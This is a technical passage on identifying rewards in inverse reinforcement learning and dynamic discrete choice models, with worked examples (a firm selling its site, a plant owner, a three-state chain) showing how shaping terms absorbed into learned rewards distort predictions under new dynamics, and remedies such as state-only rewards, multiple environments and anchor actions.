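*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) relates the payoffs of actions a and J through the matrix (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹, where F_a and F_J contain the transition probabilities for the two actions. The inverse converts J's payoffs into the value of taking J forever, and the other factor subtracts from that value its discounted average after action a. Both F_a and F_J come from the old environment.

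They also point out that any set of assumptions that determines the payoffs amounts to choosing the reference action's payoffs. If an economist chooses nonzero values that are wrong, the potential is the value of receiving the error (true payoff minus assumed payoff) at every step.

Some inverse reinforcement learning software also uses this convention. The *Identification Boundary* page of econirl's documentation describes AIRL-Het, a 2026 variant of AIRL that sets the reward of one "anchor" action to zero so that it can recover a reward for each action. The recovered rewards match the expert's own if the anchor's true reward is zero.

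### A firm that can sell its site

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A firm can wait, which earns nothing, or sell its site and close. The site sells for 8 in good times and 2 in bad times. Good times are permanent once they arrive, and bad times have a 0.5 chance of turning good by the next period. The discount factor is 0.9.

In good times the firm sells, because waiting a period reduces the value of the sale from 8 to 7.2. In bad times it waits, because selling at once yields 2, while waiting for a recovery is worth about 6.5. The value V of waiting satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × V), so V = 3.6/0.55.

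An economist now sets the payoff from selling to zero. The firm can sell only once, so the value of "always selling" is just the sale price, and the potential is 8 in good times and 2 in bad times. The fitted payoff for waiting in bad times is

0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2) − 2 = 2.5.

With shocks for which λ = 1, the firm sells in 57% of good periods and 0.7% of bad ones. From these two frequencies, the economist can use the standard formulas to calculate a payoff of 2.5 without knowing the sale prices. It then looks as if an idle firm earns 2.5 per period in a slump.

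Then the chance of recovery falls to 0.02, perhaps because the government has ended its support for the region. Waiting one period and then selling is now worth 0.9 × (0.02 × 8 + 0.98 × 2) = 1.91. Waiting until recovery, however long that takes, is worth 1.22. Selling at once is worth 2, so the firm sells.

| State and action | True payoff | Fitted payoff | Fitted payoff recomputed for a recovery chance of 0.02 |
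|---|---|---|---|
| Good times, sell | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Good times, wait | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Bad times, sell | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad times, wait | 0 | 2.5 | −0.09 |

The economist who solves the model again changes the chance of recovery but keeps the payoff of 2.5. Because selling appears to earn nothing, the model predicts that the firm waits whatever the chance of recovery, even if it is zero. The recomputed payoff is 1.91 − 2 = −0.09. This is 2.59 below 2.5, and the difference is the leftover term, 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.02) × (8 − 2).

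*Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (Norets and Tang, 2014) shows that when there are two actions, the decisions do determine the difference in value between always taking one and always taking the other. In bad times, the true value of waiting forever is 0 and of selling is 2, a difference of −2. With the fitted payoffs, waiting forever is worth −8 in good times and (2.5 − 0.45 × 8)/0.55 = −2 in bad times, while selling is worth 0, so the difference in bad times is again −2. When the chance of recovery falls to 0.02, the true difference is still −2, but the fitted difference becomes (2.5 − 0.018 × 8)/0.118, or about +20.

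Unlike the misled agents in the earlier sections, the firm in this example knows its own payoffs and adapts correctly. The forecast is wrong, and this harms whoever relies on it, such as a council that expects firms to stay.

### When the sale price is the same everywhere

Suppose instead that the site sells for 5 in both good and bad times. The potential is then 5 in both states, and setting the sale payoff to zero lowers the payoff for waiting by 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 in both. The chance of recovery doesn't affect this amount, because the sale price is the same whether or not times improve. The fitted model therefore predicts the firm's behaviour correctly at any chance of recovery, whatever the firm earns by staying open.

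A change in the discount factor would still cause an error. If the factor fell to 0.8, the correct reduction would be 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1, but the fitted payoff would still contain the old 0.5, making the firm look more willing to wait than it is.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a fuller example of the harmless case. A firm enters or leaves a market where demand is high, medium or low, and receives a scrap value of 10 if it leaves. Fitting the model with a scrap value of zero distorts the estimates badly. With a discount factor of 0.95, the true entry cost of 9 becomes an apparent bonus of 0.95 × 10 − 9 = 0.5. Yet when they change the dynamics so that all three levels of demand are equally likely in every period, the fitted model still correctly predicts that a firm outside the market enters with probability 87%.

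The example depends on the scrap value staying the same when demand changes. But in shipping, according to research by Kalouptsidi, scrap values vary dramatically with the state of the market.

### The Lucas critique

Economists infer payoffs instead of extrapolating past behaviour largely because Robert Lucas argued that decision rules change with the conditions. He was criticising the large forecasting models of the time, whose equations described how households and firms had responded to past policies. Since those responses can change under a new policy, a forecaster should estimate what the policy doesn't change, such as preferences and technology, and use that to work out the new decisions. Magnac and Thesmar call such quantities "deep structural parameters".

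The firm's tendency to wait in bad times is the kind of rule Lucas warned against extrapolating. In this example, the sale prices of 8 and 2 are deep parameters, since the policy does not affect them. The fitted payoff of 2.5 is not, because it was calculated from the old chance of recovery. An economist who treats the fitted payoff as a preference appears to follow Lucas's advice but makes the mistake he described.

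Following the advice can give a worse prediction than ignoring it. With λ = 1, the firm sells in about 23% of bad periods once recovery becomes unlikely. Someone who extrapolates the old behaviour predicts 0.7%, while the economist who solves the model again with the fitted payoffs predicts less than one in a billion.

The prediction overshoots because the absorbed potential differs by 6 between good and bad times, while the firm's soft value function differs by only about 1.5. Absorbing the value function would have reproduced the old behaviour exactly. The difference in sale prices is larger than the firm's gain from a recovery, because a firm in bad times can wait for a better price. Absorbing the sale prices therefore pushes the prediction past the old behaviour, in the wrong direction.

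### Which predictions survive

Norets and Tang prove that setting one action's payoff to an arbitrary value generally gives wrong predictions when the transition probabilities change. The predictions are right only if applying the matrix from the fitting step to the error in that payoff gives the same result under the old and new dynamics. This is the matrix form of the earlier condition for a harmless leftover term. In the worst cases, it holds only if the error is the same in every state.

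Many other policy questions involve no change in the transitions, so the absorbed term still acts as a shaping term. Whether the prediction remains correct depends on how the policy affects that term. The next table applies this reasoning to results from Norets and Tang and from Kalouptsidi and colleagues.

| Change | Predicted behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a known amount to a payoff, such as a fixed subsidy | Correct | The absorbed term is unchanged |
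| Multiply all payoffs by the same positive number | Correct | The result is shaping with a larger or smaller potential |
| Remove an action but keep the states and transitions | Correct | Shaping preserves the ranking of the remaining policies |
| Multiply only one action's payoff | Usually wrong | Part of the absorbed term is rescaled, so it is no longer shaping |
| Change the transition probabilities | Usually wrong | A leftover term appears |

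The entry example shows the difference between the first and fourth rows. A subsidy of 0.9 and a 10% cut in the entry cost of 9 are the same policy, and when demand is low both raise the true probability of entry from 73% to 80%. The model with a zero scrap value correctly predicts the effect of the fixed subsidy. But in that model the entry cost appears as a bonus of 0.5, so a 10% cut shrinks the bonus and slightly lowers predicted entry. If the economist instead sets the firm's fixed costs to zero, the estimated entry cost is 113.5, and the same 10% cut raises predicted entry to almost 100%.

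Parametric assumptions about payoffs can make some predictions about changed transitions reliable. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider payoffs that separate into a part that varies with market conditions and a part that doesn't, such as entry costs and scrap values. The data determine the part that varies, so predictions remain correct even if the market evolves differently, as in their demand example. They argue that most published predictions of this type are sound if the assumptions about payoffs behind them are correct.

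### A change in land prices

That separation fails when the scrap value depends on something whose dynamics change. In *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) simulate hotels or large shops that must own land. Both the entry cost and the scrap value rise with the price of land.

They first work out what economists estimate when setting the scrap value to zero, the most common choice in this literature. The estimated entry cost is the true entry cost minus the scrap value. The estimated fixed cost of staying open is the true fixed cost, plus what the firm could get for its assets today, minus the discounted amount it expects to get next period. For the firm with the site, the estimated fixed cost is 0 + 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, which is the same apparent income from waiting.

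In the simulation, the average land price then falls from 10 to 9. At any given current price, firms now expect a lower price next period. Potential entrants have more reason to wait for cheaper land, and existing firms have more reason to sell before the price drops, so both should be less likely to be in the market at that price. The model with a zero scrap value instead predicts that, at a land price of 10, the chance of entry rises from 5.3% to 7.3% and an existing firm's chance of staying rises from 95.7% to 96.9%.

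The wrong sign comes from the leftover term. In the simulation, the scrap value is 0.9 plus 0.96 times the land price, the discount factor is 0.95, and next period's expected price is now 0.1 lower at every current price. The discounted expected scrap value from being in the market is therefore 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09 lower than before. The fitted payoffs still include the old expectation, so they overstate the payoff from being active by 0.09 in every period. For a firm that stays indefinitely, the discounted total is 1.8.

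Cheaper land raises entry overall, because firms face low prices more often. Averaged over land prices, the true probability of entry rises from 7.1% to 10.4%. The fitted model also predicts an increase, but to 15.1%.

### Evidence from farms and exporters

Kalouptsidi and colleagues used data on American farmland to measure how much the choice of payoffs matters. Each year, a field's owner either plants crops or uses the land in another way. In an earlier model of this decision, Paul Scott set the costs of switching out of crops to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated his model, then a second one that used land sale prices to measure the value of a field directly. With the second model, they could test whether those costs were zero, and they rejected that assumption.

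Both models predict the same long-run response by farmers to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57, meaning that a 10% rise in returns increases cropland by roughly 5.7%. Such a rise is like adding a known amount to a payoff, so the zero costs don't distort the predicted response.

The models give opposite predictions for a policy that resembles a fertiliser tax. Leaving a field unplanted for a year lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser, so the policy raises the cost of replanting by 10% of the estimated benefit of that rest. The model with zero costs predicts a 32% increase in cropland in the long run, while the model with land prices predicts a 16% decrease.

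The estimated planting costs explain why. With the zero costs, planting appears to cost $722 an acre on land that had crops the year before and $2,584 after a year without them. The benefit of rest is then negative, so the tax works like a subsidy. With land prices, the costs are $1,229 and $1,119, so rest has a small benefit. (The formula printed for the tax has the opposite sign from its description, but the reported predictions match the description.)

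This case shows that a convention about payoffs can reverse a prediction made from real data, although the policy here changes a payoff, not the dynamics. The size of the error also depends on how well land prices measure what a field is worth to its owner.

Letting scrap values vary across states can also change which policy looks best. A 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout compared three ways to subsidise exporters and found that subsidies for export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidies for entry costs the lowest. Its assumptions included that a firm gets nothing when it stops exporting. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) replaces the study's assumptions with weaker ones and calculates the full range of returns consistent with the data. The ranking holds as long as scrap values are the same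 in every state, even if they are not zero. If they may vary, subsidies for entry costs could be the best of the three.

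## Remedies tried on the same cases

A remedy for absorption has to rule out potentials that the demonstrations do not. An observer can restrict the form of the reward, watch the expert under other dynamics, or use outside knowledge of some of the rewards. We can test each remedy on the small examples, though the calculations are again illustrations, not published results.

### State-only rewards

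Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues gives conditions under which a state-only reward transfers to new dynamics. It applies when the true reward depends only on the state, the training dynamics meet a condition called decomposability, and the learned state-only reward reproduces the expert's soft-optimal policy. The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant, so it is valid under all dynamics.

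The learned reward can differ from the true one only by an absorbed term, γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). In a state-only reward, this term must be the same for every action, so every action in a state must lead to the same average potential. In a deterministic environment, all the states that can directly follow s must therefore have equal potential. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if both can directly follow the same state, and links form chains, so if s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is linked to s₃. Decomposability requires all states to be linked, which makes the potential the same everywhere and the absorbed term a constant.

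The three-state example fails this condition. A and B are linked, because S can lead to either. But A and B lead only to S, and S never leads to itself, so S has no link to the other two. Cao and colleagues describe such failures as a kind of clockwork: the agent is in one set of states exactly when it was in another set a step earlier. Here it alternates between S and the pair A, B. They show that adding c to the rewards in the earlier set and subtracting c/γ in the later one leaves behaviour unchanged. With c = γm, this gives the state-only reward

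r(S) = γm, r(A) = 1 − m, r(B) = −1 − m.

A round trip through A still earns γm + γ(1 − m) = γ, and one through B still earns −γ. The absorbed potential is m at both A and B and 0 at S. Since A and B have the same potential, swapping the two actions doesn't mislead the agent, and it correctly switches to b.

Now let S gain a third action, "stay". The true reward for staying is 0, so the agent should keep making round trips through A, which are worth γ/(1 − γ²) in total. But the learned reward pays γm at S at every step, so staying forever is worth γm/(1 − γ). The agent therefore stays forever once

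m > 1/(1 + γ).

For γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.526, and an agent above it gets a true return of 0 instead of 4.74. The γm term is left over from training, where leaving S always led to a potential of m, and the agent still receives it when it doesn't move.

The smallest-squares rule chooses m = 0, which is right here only by luck. Another expert might earn nothing at S and lose 1 at A and 3 at B. This expert also prefers A to B by 2, so its demonstrations look the same. It makes round trips only because it has no alternative, and it would rather stay at S. The rule gives both experts the same learned reward, +1 for A and −1 for B, so the agent that learns from the second expert makes round trips that lose 4.74 in total. If "stay" had been available in training, it would have linked S to A and B, and the two experts' demonstrations would have differed. In the gridworld, moves into walls provided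 such links because they left the agent where it was.

### Random transitions and the linking condition

Fu and colleagues conclude in their proof that all successors of a state must have the same potential, but when outcomes are random, only the average potentials have to match. Cao and colleagues note that linking alone cannot be enough. If there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the expert has no choice to make, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward.

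The traveller's shortcut is a less extreme case. The harbour, the bog and the inn are all linked, since each can follow the start. But a state-only reward can still pay 10 − x for leaving the harbour, 9x for leaving the bog and 6 for leaving the inn. At the training odds the shortcut averages

0.9(10 − x) + 0.1 × 9x = 9

for any x. When the chance of success falls to 0.3, the average becomes 3 + 6x, and the traveller wrongly takes the shortcut if x exceeds ½. With x = 1, both outcomes pay 9, which is the full insurance that a next-state reward could also provide. The smallest-squares rule gives x ≈ 0.87, so an ordinary fit of a state-only reward fails here too.

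Cao and colleagues replace the condition with an exact one (their Corollary 3). A state-only reward is determined up to a constant if and only if every potential whose average next value is the same for all actions in each state is constant. By their Corollary 4, linking suffices if the environment is deterministic, or if each state offers as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. The traveller has only two actions for three possible next states. A ferry that reaches the harbour with probability 0.8 and the bog with probability 0.2 would supply the third. The expert would value the shortcut at 9 and the ferry at 8, and the difference of 1 must be a tenth of the gap between harbour and bog, so the gap is 10 and x = 0.

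### What a state-only reward cannot express

A state-only reward is no help if the expert cares about actions. Demonstrations can sometimes reveal this. By Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues, a state-only reward can explain a policy only if some function v of the state satisfies

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E_T[v(s')|s,a] − E_T[v(s')|s,b])

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. For the plant owner in summer, the log-ratio of watering to leaving is 0.51 for a healthy plant and 2.01 for a dry one. Watering raises the chance of a healthy plant tomorrow by ½ in the first case and by 1 in the second, so under a state-only reward the second number would have to be twice the first, or 1.01. It is larger by exactly 1, the effort of watering.

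An engineer who imposes a state-only reward anyway removes any penalty for watering. A strictly optimal agent that prefers healthy plants then waters daily in both summer and winter, although daily watering is right only in summer. It does no better than an agent that copies the summer policy. More generally, if two actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, a state-only reward makes them equally good, so it cannot penalize only one of them. In a greenhouse where healthy plants never dry out, watering and not watering them would be equally good under this reward.

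The econirl documentation reports a diagnostic run of AIRL on action-dependent payoffs in which all eight numerical checks failed and the learned policy's total variation distance from the correct one was 0.40. For the state-only mode, it advises that if the distance is still above 0.10 after 200 rounds and the discriminator's loss is stuck above log 2, the reward almost certainly has the wrong form, which more training would not fix.

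A milder restriction works for the plant. Suppose the observer assumes that the reward consists of one number for a healthy plant and one number, w, for the effort of watering, whatever the plant's condition. Let d be the difference in soft value between a healthy plant and a dry one. The two log-ratios then give

0.45d − w = 0.51 and 0.9d − w = 2.01,

so d is about 3.35 and w is 1. No absorbed term fits this form except a constant, and the observer recovers the owner's reward from one summer. The result depends on the assumption that watering a dry plant takes the same effort as watering a healthy one.

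### A second environment

An observer can watch the same expert under different dynamics instead of restricting the reward. ConTraIRL combined several environments with neural networks. In a small problem, we can calculate exactly what each extra environment adds.

Two environments together determine the reward up to a constant if they are value-distinguishing. Adamczyk and colleagues point out that they are not value-distinguishing if shaping the reward with a non-constant potential Φ in one environment can give the same altered reward as shaping it with a non-constant potential Ψ in the other.

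For the three states before and after the swap, the two absorbed terms must agree on each of the four state-action pairs:

- S, action a: γΦ(A) − Φ(S) = γΨ(B) − Ψ(S)
- S, action b: γΦ(B) − Φ(S) = γΨ(A) − Ψ(S)
- A: γΦ(S) − Φ(A) = γΨ(S) − Ψ(A)
- B: γΦ(S) − Φ(B) = γΨ(S) − Ψ(B)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Φ(A) − Φ(B) = Ψ(B) − Ψ(A). Subtracting the fourth from the third gives Φ(A) − Φ(B) = Ψ(A) − Ψ(B). Both can hold only if Φ(A) = Φ(B). This rules out the potential that misled the agent after the swap, +1 at A and −1 at B. A potential of m at both A and B is still possible, and it leads to the same rewards as the state-only fit. An observer who has seen both environments can still learn a reward that makes the agent stay at S forever.

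Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action and environment, they form the matrix I − γT_a, where T_a holds the transition probabilities for action a. They put the two environments side by side and stack the actions, which gives 2n columns for n states. Each pair of potentials with matching absorbed terms gives a combination of columns that sums to zero. Constants always provide one such pair, so the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank 2n − 1. The three-state example would need rank 5, but its matrix has only four rows, one for each state-action pair.

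Larger environments usually offer more choices. Rolland and colleagues drew random transitions for 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 draws. A gridworld with 100 cells also met the rank requirement when the agent's moves had different probabilities of going wrong in the two environments. Changing only the discount factor can also work, but the requirement is then the same as for recovering a state-only reward from one expert, and the three states don't meet it.

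Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can fully determine the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of what the agent does. A plant owner who enjoys sunshine waters the same way as one who doesn't, because watering doesn't affect the weather. The remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless until the agent gains some influence over that part of the state.

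A known end date can replace the second environment. Suppose the plant owner moves out on a fixed day and nothing after it matters. On the last morning, watering takes effort and brings no benefit, so a soft-optimal owner leaves the plant alone with probability 73%, whether it is healthy or dry, which reveals the effort. A day earlier, having a healthy plant the next day is worth 3 more than having a dry one, and the owner leaves a healthy plant alone with probability 41%, which reveals that difference. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that do not change over time, provided that the agent can reach every state after the same number of steps and that its actions have sufficiently varied effects. The three-state example fails again, because the agent is at S only on every second step.

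### How different the environments must be

The rank test is pass-or-fail and assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case that passes the test but where transfer fails badly. It has two states, and the expert earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 changes the odds of the next state by an amount β. The case passes for any positive β, but when β is small, the opposite of the true reward also explains the experts in both environments almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to remain in state 1, an agent with the opposite reward falls 4.81 short of the best return.

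They propose measuring an angle instead, as in their result for a single expert. In each environment, the set of terms that a reward could absorb contains the constants, so the smallest angle between the two sets is always zero. The next smallest, called the second principal angle, is positive exactly when the rank test passes. If this angle is θ and both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the shortfall in any other environment is at most proportional to ε/sin²(θ/2).

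For the plant in summer and winter, θ is about 15 degrees. If the second season were barely different, so that a healthy plant left alone stayed healthy with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, θ would be 0.3 degrees and the bound more than 2,000 times larger, because the demonstrations would barely distinguish the right reward from a wrong one. In the real winter, the owner leaves a healthy plant unwatered on 65% of days, while the reward that absorbed potentials of 10 and 0 predicts 5%, so a few weeks of observation would rule that reward out. In the barely different season, the owner would leave a healthy plant unwatered on 38.2% of days, and the same reward would predict 36.4%. The observer would need about 3,000 mornings with a healthy plant before the difference reached two standard errors.

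The bound helps in choosing which environments to combine, but its numerical value is less useful because the constant can be very large. For soft-optimal experts, the constant contains exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is almost 500 million.

The trend in their experiment matches the theorem. They learned a reward in a gridworld from two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and varied the wind's strength. They tested the reward in a south wind, and in still air with the actions' directions shifted cyclically by one. Stronger wind increased the angle between the two training environments, and the learned reward transferred better to both tests.

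### Choosing where to watch the expert

When demonstrations are expensive and changing the environment is cheap, the observer can decide where to ask for the next one. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Their algorithm works in two phases:

1. In the warm-up, it requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward.
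2. After that, it uses the estimate to calculate how much each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstration where this is greatest.

The curvature of the fitting loss measures how informative an environment is, and it is zero along any direction that the reward could absorb in that environment. The analysis assumes a soft-optimal expert with a known λ and a reward built from known features. After a long enough warm-up, the worst shortfall in true return across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the number of environments, whereas the rate that can be guaranteed for using the environments in turn worsens as their number grows.

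In unseen environments, the bound has a second term for directions that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. In the three-state example, the common potential of A and B is such a direction. It determines whether the agent stays at S, but no number of demonstrations from before and after the swap can identify it.

In Villin and colleagues' randomly generated problems, the learner could also spread its 100 demonstrations over ten environments. The table gives the largest shortfall in unseen environments, with the earlier single-environment results for comparison. In the even set, rewards transferred about equally poorly between all pairs of training environments. In the uneven set, some environments resembled each other and others were isolated.

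| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One fixed environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

In the even set, almost all the gain comes from using several environments, and choosing among them adds little. In the uneven set, the choice matters more, and using the environments in turn barely beats copying the expert. The warm-up that the theory requires slightly worsens the results, which Villin and colleagues take as a sign that their guarantee is too cautious.

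Another test used 100 random mazes, each with 49 states. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no cell it can reach is better than any other. In the three-state example, too, the most useful addition was an option that a good agent would seldom use.

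All these problems were small enough to solve exactly, and the method needs a separate optimal policy for each environment. Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work.

### An action with known payoffs

Setting one action's payoff to zero by convention did harm in the plant and firm examples, but the same calculation becomes a remedy if the observer actually knows one action's payoff in every state. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on such an anchor action. The method allows random transitions and action-dependent rewards, neither of which the guarantees of Fu and colleagues cover.

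The method first estimates the expert's policy, then the value of the anchor action, and then the reward. For a soft-optimal expert, V_soft(s) = Q_soft(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) for any action a. Writing g(s) for the anchor's known payoff and v for V_soft,

v(s) = g(s) + γE_T[v(s')] − λ log π(anchor|s),

where s' is the state that follows the anchor action. This gives one equation per state, so nothing remains free.

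Suppose we know that the reward for leaving the plant alone is 3 when it is healthy and 0 when it is dry. The owner leaves a dry plant alone with a log-probability of −2.14, so v(dry) = 0.9 v(dry) + 2.14, which gives 21.4. The log-probability for a healthy plant is −0.98, so v(healthy) = 3 + 0.45 v(healthy) + 0.45 v(dry) + 0.98, which gives 24.7. These are the owner's true values, and they give the correct rewards for watering, 2 when the plant is healthy and −1 when it is dry.

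Geng and colleagues suggest "doing nothing" as a typical anchor, with a reward of zero. This works for the firm that can sell its site, because waiting earns nothing. An economist who anchored waiting instead of selling would recover the sale prices of 8 and 2 and forecast the firm's response correctly. The anchor doesn't work for the plant, because an owner who does nothing still has a healthy plant to enjoy. It barely helps with the three states. A and B offer only one action each, so the observer would have to know in advance the reward for leaving them, which is almost the whole reward function.

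The anchor can be approximate. If the observer underestimates the payoff from leaving a healthy plant by e, the learned reward absorbs a potential difference of e/0.55, and the winter penalty is 0.36e/0.55. A strictly optimal agent chooses the wrong winter plan only when this penalty exceeds 0.73, so any assumed payoff above about 1.9 leads to the right plan.

Demonstrations from one environment cannot show whether the anchor is right. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) makes the same assumption and notes that the optimal policy is the same whatever payoff the observer assumes. It concludes that an arbitrary choice is justified if the aim is to find any reward compatible with the policy, but that aim does not include transfer. A second environment can test the anchor. Once recovery becomes unlikely, the firm sells far more often in bad periods than the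 model with a zero sale payoff predicts.

### Re-optimising with other potentials

Before using a learned reward under new dynamics, an engineer can check whether the absorbed potential matters there. The check requires models of both T and T' but not the true reward:

1. Choose several potentials and calculate the absorbed term for each under the training dynamics T.
2. Add each term to the learned reward. All the resulting rewards explain the demonstrations equally well.
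3. Find the best policy for each of them under T' and compare the policies.

The gridworld reward that has absorbed the whole value function makes the agent push against the new wall forever. Lowering the potential of the top-left cell by 1, with the others unchanged, adds an extra leftover term of −0.9 to moving up from the middle-left cell, because that move used to lead to the top-left cell. Pushing forever then has a learned return of −8.1 from the start, against −1.39 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour. The two rewards explain the expert equally well but give different plans, so an engineer who compares them can see that the demonstrations do not determine what the agent should do.

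The check is very strict if the reward can take any value for each state and action. For a soft-optimal expert, λ log π is always among the rewards that fit, and optimizing it gives the old policy under any dynamics. All the versions can agree only if the old policy is still the best one, in which case copying it would work just as well. An unrestricted reward learned from a single environment is therefore never certain to do better than a copy of the old policy.

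The check is more useful when combined with another remedy, because the engineer then adds only the terms that remedy has not ruled out. For instance, demonstrations from before and after the swap rule out all terms except those with equal potentials at A and B. Every version then gives the same plan if the two actions swap again, but m = 0 and m = 1 give different plans once the agent can stay at S.

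Rolland and colleagues prove an exact version for soft-optimal agents. Rewards learned from two environments all give the right policy in a third if and only if watching the expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They express this as another comparison of matrix ranks, which avoids trying potentials one by one. In a gridworld where a random wind pushed the agent, no number of experts determined the reward. But after four experts, each acting under a different wind pattern, further experts added no information, and an agent trained on the learned reward behaved optimally under a new pattern. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for full identification, but the rewards learned at two levels of volatility still predicted the firm's behaviour correctly at a third, much higher level.

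The size of the potentials also matters for a strictly optimal agent, because small potentials may not change its plan. In the grid, the agent would still have pushed if the top-left cell's potential had been lowered by only 0.1. An engineer who sees no disagreement should therefore repeat the check with larger potentials, up to the largest difference in value between states that seems plausible for the task. If the plans do disagree, the states where they choose different actions are good places to ask the expert for another demonstration.
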